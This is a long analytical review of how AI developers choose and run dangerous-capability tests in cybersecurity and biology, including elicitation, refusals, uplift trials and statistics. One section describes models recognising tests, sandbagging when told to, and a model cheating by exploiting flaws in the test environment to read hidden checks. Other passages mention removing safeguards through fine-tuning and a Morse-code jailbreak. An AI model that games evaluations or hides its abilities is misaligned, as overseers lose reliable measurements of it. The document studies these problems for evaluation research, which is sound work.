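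A company can also learn about some harms after release, from complaints and from how people use the product, and then make changes, but it can't safely learn about a pandemic that way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that expert probing and studies with human participants take longer than automated tests and need human expertise throughout, so a company that tried to cover many dangers might end up with only simple question-and-answer tests for each. A harm missing from the framework may also get attention elsewhere. Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other risks.

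The argument from market forces looks weak for self-harm, given the number of lawsuits. But those lawsuits are mainly about how a chatbot behaves with a vulnerable person, and a capability test may be the wrong way to measure that. A narrow scope for dangerous-capability tests seems reasonable, as long as the company claims only to have checked for the dangers on its list. Leaving the scope unexplained is much less reasonable, since an explanation would take only a page or two.

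### From real attacks to tests

Once a company has chosen a danger, it needs tests that represent it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a method they developed at Google DeepMind for choosing such tests. They argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the time, skill and money needed for the most demanding parts of an attack. For example, an expert may need months to find an unknown flaw in a piece of software. If a model does much of that work, groups that previously lacked the resources for the attack can try it. Tests should therefore concentrate on these demanding parts.

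The team first collected a "basket" of attacks, like the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued, along with breach investigations by the security firm Mandiant and a public database of major incidents. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and would probably benefit from AI. This left seven types: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of inserting hostile code into websites or their databases, and exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

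They then divided attacks into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker researches the target, builds the weapon, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs software, controls that software remotely and finally carries out their aim, such as stealing data.

To find the stages that take the most time and money, the team drew up a list of likely bottlenecks from Mandiant's data. They checked it by asking ten of Google's own hacking experts to analyze thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct spending each stage would require if a Google security specialist of median skill repeated the attack without AI. Seven attacks received estimates from two experts each, and the other six from one. Another expert then reviewed each set of estimates.

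The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the attack's total cost. Building the weapon was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36 percent of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 percent, while installing software was a bottleneck in only two.

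Rodriguez and colleagues then wanted tests that would measure how much easier a model makes an attack. The tests would record how fast and reliably the model works, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. In practice, they selected 50 challenges from the private library of an outside firm, Pattern Labs, choosing ones that required the bottleneck skills.

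Finally, they ran the challenges on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They published its success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, but not how much cheaper any attack had become. Readers still have to infer that a model that can solve a challenge would save a real attacker money.

Even so, the method showed that Gemini was considerably better at challenges on avoiding detection than at those on exploiting software flaws, which a conventional set of tests might have missed. Evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and paid much less attention to avoiding detection and keeping access to a network after breaking in. Google DeepMind has continued to use the approach. For the Gemini 3 models, it added harder challenges that simulate whole attacks and cover all seven types, according to the Future of Life Institute.

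### What the method leaves to judgement

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that cost estimates are subjective and depend on context. Several other choices also affect the final set of tests.

The basket reflects past attacks. Its record of AI misuse comes from known hacking groups that used Gemini, so it can't include groups Google hasn't detected or methods nobody has tried. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which no human attacker ordered, would not have been in it. The team also doesn't say how it weighed its three criteria when they conflicted, as with a rare but very destructive attack.

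The choice of imagined attacker may matter even more. A median specialist at Google has skills that a beginner lacks, so a stage that is easy for the specialist may be the one that stops the beginner. If the experts had estimated how hard each stage of the same attacks would be for beginners, they might have found different bottlenecks, and the team would have chosen different challenges.

The 10 percent threshold is a convention, and cost is only a rough guide to what stops attackers. A stage that takes two days can still stop everyone who lacks a rare skill it requires. With only thirteen attacks, a single case can also distort the averages. The final stage cost an average of $525,000 with the SolarWinds attack and $16,500 without it.

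These are real weaknesses, but outsiders can see them because the team published its assumptions. Someone who doubts the 10 percent threshold can try 5 percent and see whether the list of bottlenecks changes.

### Tests that were already there

Companies often choose tests for more practical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers comparing a new model with an older one look for benchmarks that track general ability, still separate strong models from weaker ones, and give steady results when the wording of a question changes. It gives LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, as an example. These criteria are good for comparing models, but none of them concerns attackers, so a company that relied on them alone could measure its model's progress accurately without ever testing the skill an attacker most needs.

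Using an existing test is not a problem in itself. Rodriguez and colleagues used existing challenges after working out which skills they needed to test. The same benchmark can also serve two purposes. Anthropic used CyberGym, a set of tasks about vulnerabilities in real software, in its risk assessment of Opus 4.7, while Z.ai published GLM-5's score on it without relating it to risk, according to the Future of Life Institute.

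The reasons a company gives for a test usually show whether it derived the test from a threat. CSIS proposes that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, the attacker and what the attacker already has, and the bottleneck the model would weaken. They should then describe the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, the obstacles that remain, and any benefit to defenders. A company that started from a threat should be able to specify at least the outcome, the attacker and the bottleneck. These are fairly easy to identify for Anthropic's test of whether Opus 4.7 can help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. The attacker needs DNA, the supplier checks orders for dangerous sequences, and the model might help the attacker get past the check.

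Companies also choose tests for reasons of measurement or convenience. Anthropic kept the cyber tests it had used for its Mythos model so that it could compare a later model with Mythos. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, because they required internet access. Both decisions are understandable, but neither is evidence that the chosen tests cover the danger. Readers can check whether any steps in the threat have no test, and whether the company acknowledges those gaps.

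A company may also write its threat model after choosing its tests. One way to check is to ask whether a different threat would have led to different tests. If a company uses the same biology quiz to assess the danger from beginners and from well-funded teams of experts, the threat model probably had little influence on the choice of test.

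## Getting a model to show its full ability

A capable model can score low even on a well-chosen test if testers elicit its abilities poorly, for example by not giving it a tool it needs or by allowing only one attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits how the ability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

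Thorough elicitation matters most when a company wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because nearly every flaw in elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. Users also have more time than the testers had to find better methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. It concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". That seems too pessimistic for a model that scores far below a threshold.

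### Refusals

Testing a helpful-only model separates a model's ability from its willingness to help. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test their models with and without safeguards and report both results.

The results without safeguards show what an attacker could do after getting around them. An attacker might reword a request until the model complies, use the company's own fine-tuning service to train the refusals away, or steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The results with safeguards show whether the refusals work. A model that has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses dangerous requests may be acceptable on the company's own servers and too risky to publish for download. If a model lacks the ability but refuses unreliably, the company can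 probably release it, but needs better safeguards before building a stronger model.

Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports up to early 2025 and praised OpenAI for reporting o1's results both with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although it let customers fine-tune the model without restricting the training data. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often they still refused. Meta described some hacking tests as run "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused. A company that says it removed the safeguards should therefore report how often the model refused during the test.

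The same paper includes a small demonstration with four commercial models. The researchers couldn't get helpful-only versions, so they estimated the models' chemistry knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 percent on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while o1 complied with only 10 to 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on the multiple-choice questions and also complied with 10 to 15 percent of the unsafe requests.

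Thirty-nine questions are too few to show that GPT-4o was dangerous. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, describes its thresholds of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance as arbitrary. If the knowledge threshold had been 80 percent, all four models would have passed it. The experiment does show that a model's knowledge doesn't always match its compliance, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

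To show that its model is incapable of anything dangerous, a company needs only the test result without safeguards. If the helpful-only model can't do anything dangerous, how well the released model refuses doesn't affect that verdict. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should still measure refusals, because they need to know whether their safeguards will hold for stronger models. That is a good reason to run both tests. For Gemini 1.5, Google didn't report the result without safeguards.

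When a company makes a helpful-only model, it creates a more dangerous version that somebody could steal, but the change doesn't seem to reduce the model's knowledge much. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned open Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, the models refused far less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions.

### Tools and time

A model needs surrounding software, often called a scaffold or harness, to run a program or search a network. The model writes commands, and the software carries them out and returns the results. The design of this software can matter more than the choice of model.

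In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". The testers showed each model a program's source code and asked for an input that would make the program fail. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this was unrealistically hard, since human researchers find flaws by trying ideas and seeing what happens. They repeated the tests with their own software, Naptime, which let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its answer worked. The table shows average scores on tests about buffer overflows, a type of flaw in which too much input overwrites neighbouring memory. A score of 1.00 means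 the model fully solved every challenge.

| Model | Meta's method, 1 try | Meta's method, 10 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Meta had reported a score of 5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, and the new score was 100 percent. AI Lab Watch cites this as a case of very poor elicitation by Meta. But GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's model, so the new result undermined Meta's general conclusion about language models, not a safety verdict on a Meta product.

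Most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from the Naptime software. The model scored 0.71 on a single try with Naptime, but only 0.12 with ten tries using Meta's method. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing, and Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models had trouble chaining the tools reliably. A tester therefore can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed amount to every model's score.

Small changes also made a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 over twenty tries with Naptime, and up to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. On a second set of tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over twenty tries rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when they raised its step limit from 16 to 32.

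Some of the higher scores were misleading because several challenges in the second set had an easy solution that the test's designers hadn't intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty tries fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They also thought models would have to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's tests provided very little evidence for its view of the danger in 2024, though that view may well have been right.

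### Fine-tuning and the attacker's resources

Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This can help if the model has the relevant knowledge but stops too early or answers in the wrong form. Fine-tuning takes more work than rewriting a prompt, and a company has to decide how much of it to do.

Testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as an attacker could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades companies' policies, quotes one policy that ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the attackers in each threat model. The policy's methods include fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and groups of cooperating models. The study gave it 75 percent on this point. To score higher, the company would have had to say what resources it assumed attackers have, and perhaps how much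 computing it used for fine-tuning.

How thoroughly a test should draw out a model's abilities depends on who might misuse the model and how the company releases it. A beginner using a chatbot probably can't fine-tune it. A well-funded group that has stolen the weights can, and so can anyone with modest skills if the company publishes the weights. A test without fine-tuning might be adequate for assessing the risk from the beginner but nearly useless for assessing the risk from the other two.

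### How much repeated attempts matter

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails a single try with probability 1 - p and fails all k tries with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

If p, the chance of success on one try, is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 - 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If p is 1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent in ten tries and about 63 percent in a hundred.

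By the same formula, a model with a 10 percent success rate will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, so a few failures prove little. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports better evidence from eleven challenges that test whether the model understands its own situation. The model failed all 50 trials on eight of them. A model with a 6 percent success rate would fail 50 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so the true rate on each of those eight was probably below 6 percent, at least with the prompts and tools Google used.

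The formula applies to a single task and can be very inaccurate when applied to an average across tasks. On the corrected version of their second set of tests, Glazunov and Brand found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 32 percent of the challenges on one try. If every challenge had been equally hard, it should have solved about 98 percent within ten tries. It solved 51 percent within ten and 55 percent within twenty. The model apparently couldn't solve some challenges no matter how many times it tried, so the testers had to run the extra attempts to find out how much they would help.

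Repeated attempts reflect real use when failed attempts have little consequence and the user can recognise success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can run a model a hundred times and keep the one input that crashes the program. An attacker inside a company's network may get only one chance, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. A model may give a beginner in a laboratory ten explanations for a failed experiment, one of them correct, and the beginner may need weeks to find out which.

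Anthropic once gave another reason for counting repeated attempts, which AI Lab Watch quotes with approval. The company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected that somebody could easily improve a model with a 10 percent success rate. On this view, an occasional success suggests ability that better elicitation would bring out, so repeated attempts are worth counting even if an attacker would get only one.

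### Two disputed scores in AI research

Each of RE-Bench's seven AI research tasks takes a human expert several hours. A score of 0 means that the model has not improved on a weak starting solution, and a score of 1 means that it has matched a good solution written by a person. (Whether success on such tasks shows that a model can do real research is a separate question.)

According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later changed it to about 0.72. The May 9, 2025 edition of the model card gives 0.73, and Google says there that it recalculated the score using METR's methodology, which credits the model for its best attempts.

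The lower figure is for a typical attempt, and the higher one is what a user would get by running the model many times and keeping the best result. The higher figure is the better guide to this danger, because each RE-Bench attempt produces a score, which makes the best one easy to choose, and a company automating its own research would presumably choose it.

Google changed the score but not its argument. The card still said that the model was "far from matching human performance" and achieved roughly 10 to 30 percent of expert performance on average. Google also still cited "poor median performance" to argue that the model couldn't greatly speed up AI research. That verdict may have been right, since Google had set its alert threshold for RE-Bench above human performance. But the card didn't disclose the threshold, so readers who saw the new score of 0.73 in the table couldn't tell whether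 an argument that fitted the old score still held.

Taking the best of many attempts can also exaggerate a model's ability. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of automated-research benchmarks, notes that testers who select the best of several noisy scores need to evaluate that solution again. Suppose ten solutions all deserve 0.50, but random error moves each measured score up or down by about 0.10. The highest score will average about 0.65. Scoring the winning solution a second time removes most of this error. The survey also points out that the 32-hour human result on RE-Bench combines four separate attempts, so comparing it with a single model run would be unfair to the model.

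The other disputed score is Anthropic's. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on a subset of RE-Bench. METR had previously measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker. This is the most likely explanation, though differences in computing equipment or scoring may have contributed. Either way, the score of 0.24 couldn't show by itself that Sonnet 3.7 was weak at AI research.

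These scores are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's data and a simpler pass-or-fail measure, lists a 97 percent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6.

### What companies disclose about elicitation

Reed and colleagues found no system card from spring 2025 that gave full details of elicitation, though Google's card described some useful checks. Google staff read the best, median and worst attempts on RE-Bench and at least one attempt from each hacking environment. They also used AI to look for obvious cheating and found none. Reading the attempts is one of the easiest ways to find out whether a model failed because of a broken tool or a misunderstood instruction.

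According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, leading companies now test helpful-only models. Outside testers also get more access and support. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

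That access helps METR, but readers of a system card still depend on what the company discloses. It would help them to know whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. In Glazunov and Brand's second set of tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.53 with twenty tries and 0.67 with forty, so stopping at twenty would have understated what the model could do. If extra tries, time and better tools no longer raise the score, the company has a much stronger case that it has found the model's limit.

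### Models that recognise tests, underperform or cheat

More tools and more attempts reveal a model's ability only if the model does the task as intended. Testers can no longer assume that it will, partly because models have become good at distinguishing tests from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to classify them. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.50. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each commercial model family, the newest model scored highest.

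Measuring how well a model recognises tests also requires elicitation. The questions that worked best for one model sometimes worked poorly for another, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each. They also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. During a real test, a model may never consider whether it is being tested, or may notice and carry on as normal. But Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 percent to 80 percent during training, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

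A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge test, then told the models to aim for lower ones. The models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at underperforming. This shows that models can hide ability when told to. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted, although researchers have reported a few cases of that.

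*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests a method, borrowed from clinical psychology, for detecting deliberate underperformance. A person who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will do about as well as chance. Someone who does much worse must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. On the invented company's quiz of 200 questions with four options each, guessing would give about 50 correct answers, and a score below 38 would be suspicious. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will score about as well as one that guesses, so this check could easily miss it.

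Cheating can create the opposite problem by making a model look more capable than it is. METR ran into this when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it exploited flaws in the test environment to learn what the hidden checks contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

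| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

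METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. A company that published only the 11.3-hour figure would have followed METR's usual rule but misled readers about how precise the measurement was.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model was misbehaving less or hiding it better, and traditional pre-release tests don't give them that access.

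## Biology and chemistry tests and what people can do in a laboratory

In most tests for biological and chemical danger, testers ask a model questions or give it a planning task, then grade what it writes. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, handle them, notice mistakes and repeat failed steps. Researchers have begun running experiments with human participants to find out how well scores on these tests predict success at that kind of work.

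### What each kind of test stands for

Multiple-choice questions test the science someone would have to learn at the start of a project. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the information in such questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. If that is right, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that gets the basics wrong can hardly help someone learn them, but people may still be unable to cause harm even with help from a model that scores well.

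In a troubleshooting test, the model reads a description of an experiment that has gone wrong and has to say what to change. These tests are meant to represent the point at which a beginner working alone would get stuck. SecureBio built one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, and also has a Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures that experts had written down. These tests leave out a part of the job that beginners find hard. A beginner might tell the model only that the cells look odd, but whoever wrote the test question has already noticed the problem, picked out the facts that matter and put them in technical language.

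Long planning tasks require a model to work through many connected stages, often with search tools and specialist software. They are a proxy for organising a project, but they don't show whether anyone could carry out the plan, so a model can get full marks for a procedure that would soon fail in a laboratory.

Design tasks represent a more advanced threat, in which someone tries to make something new instead of following a published method. Anthropic and its partner Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on predicting what biological sequences do and designing new ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on protein and DNA design. These tests are mainly relevant to what trained people with a laboratory could do, since a beginner could not make the design or check that it works.

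In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and try to get dangerous help from it. Google DeepMind's experts work through a scenario stage by stage and compare the model's help with a summary of what the web already offers. This can cover more of a threat than a fixed set of questions. But an expert knows what to ask next and recognises a wrong answer, so may get much more out of a model than a beginner would. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro thought it might save time for technically trained users, but found that it gave less trained users minimal benefit and sometimes made things worse.

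An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model. Depending on the task, it can test how well they find information, write a plan or work at a laboratory bench. Even a laboratory trial usually leaves out buying equipment and avoiding detection.

There is much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Anthropic's red team for Opus 4.7 had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, and all the uplift trials described below were in biology. A company that gives one verdict on "chemical and biological" risk may have hardly any evidence about the chemical part.

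### How the answer format changes the result

A test's answer format can affect whether two models look equal or clearly different. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o1 and o3 tied at 59 percent when they had to pick one right answer, but scored 35 and 44 percent when they had to pick every right answer. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

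Some arithmetic shows why the harder format separates models so well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe questions with between four and ten statements, all of which the model must correctly mark as true or false. Suppose a question has five statements and the model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is

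q^5

If a model judges each statement correctly 81 percent of the time, it gets about 35 percent of the five-statement questions right. At 85 percent, it gets about 44 percent right. These are the scores of o1 and o3, so a difference of four percentage points on single statements could have produced the nine-point difference between them. This is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and the judgments aren't independent. Guessing is also nearly useless in this harder format. Someone who tosses a coin for each of five statements will get one question in 32 right, compared with one in five on a multiple-choice test with five options and one right answer.

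Strict marking suits a task in which one bad piece of advice ruins the work, but it is too harsh if the user can try the model's suggestions one at a time and drop those that don't help. A company should therefore choose between the two formats based on how it thinks an attacker would use the advice, and explain its choice.

In its system card for o3, OpenAI explained that it had changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Reed and colleagues praise the company for saying so clearly. The open-ended form is closer to laboratory work, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers.

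### What it means to beat the experts

By early 2025, models had begun to outscore human specialists on these tests. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test.

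Such results show that the models wrote better answers than the experts under the test's conditions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have days, could ask a colleague, and could run a small experiment to find out what went wrong. The questions were also very hard. Experts averaged 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model could get seven questions in ten wrong and still beat them.

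The size of the expert group matters too. For its set of 52 procedures, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 12 people with PhDs. Its reference point was 36.4 percent, the score that only the top fifth of them exceeded. That figure depends on the scores of just two or three people, and a different group of 12 biologists might have put it several points higher or lower.

A company does lose one argument for safety when its model outscores experts. If a model scores below specialists, the company can argue that an attacker would gain little expert help from it. The METR post says that companies could rely on biology benchmarks in this way until recently, but now need trials with people. A model that outscores virologists may still be of little use to a beginner, but the company has to show that with other evidence.

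### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested whether novices can use information from the models. They had 57 participants work on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Some participants could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet.

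Novices with the models got about 17 percent of the problems right, and novices without them about 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that number is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28 percent, novices without them 5 percent, and experts 22 percent. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

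This is strong evidence that a novice can get expert-level answers out of a model. But the models usually did better without the novice. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 49 percent and the novices using models scored 25 percent. The novices were apparently failing to get or use good answers, perhaps because they asked poor questions or distrusted correct advice. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

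Novices did no better with the models on the long virology task, scoring 53 percent with them and 58 percent without. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. If so, the models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right source. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

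The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with the models and without them. They answered many questions, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online.

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues go further than their experiment allows. They write that models may be lowering a historical barrier to biological weapons, "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and have trouble writing down. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so it can't show whether models supply this knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the effect in a physical laboratory "remains an urgent open question".

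### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety filters were off.

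The participants had five tasks, all using harmless materials, that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers gave each participant a goal and a laboratory, but no procedure and no teaching beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

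The team's preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with models and five people without them did so. The table shows this result and the main secondary ones. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
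| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated afterwards | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The clearest evidence that models helped, though only suggestive, came from the task of growing cells. The group with models succeeded about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference among all participants. The difference in success rates was significant only among people who attended regularly. Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests for the success rates, which check only for a benefit and make significance easier to reach.

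The estimate of 1.42 needs similar care. Because so few people finished, the researchers decided afterwards to combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and predict the effect on a similar task that nobody had attempted. The model gave an 85.5 percent probability that language models help at all. Its interval runs from a moderate disadvantage to more than two and a half times the success rate. (The interval for the main result happens to have the same upper end, but it comes from a different calculation.)

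Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them reached every step except finishing the DNA assembly. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks.

The participants' opinions were consistent with these results. As the weeks passed, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less impressed by them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches a beginner things that a written description doesn't.

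### Why a null result doesn't mean no uplift

Only four people with models and five without them succeeded, so chance had a large influence on the main result. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been slightly ahead, at 7.8 percent. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or raising it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

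A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise a novice's chance of success from 6.6 percent to roughly 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

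The trial is much better evidence against very large effects. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with models, or about 21 people, would finish, but only four did. Anyone who expected mid-2025 models to turn a large share of novices into competent virologists has good reason to change their mind.

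In the internet-only group, about one novice in fifteen completed the three core tasks in eight weeks without AI. The METR post says that novices' basic ability had been a major point of disagreement. But these people had a working laboratory and did each task separately. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that they could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project on their own.

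The trial may also understate or overstate what a real attacker would gain. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret pictures. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, and other companies might build better tools around it in the meantime. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The researchers say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

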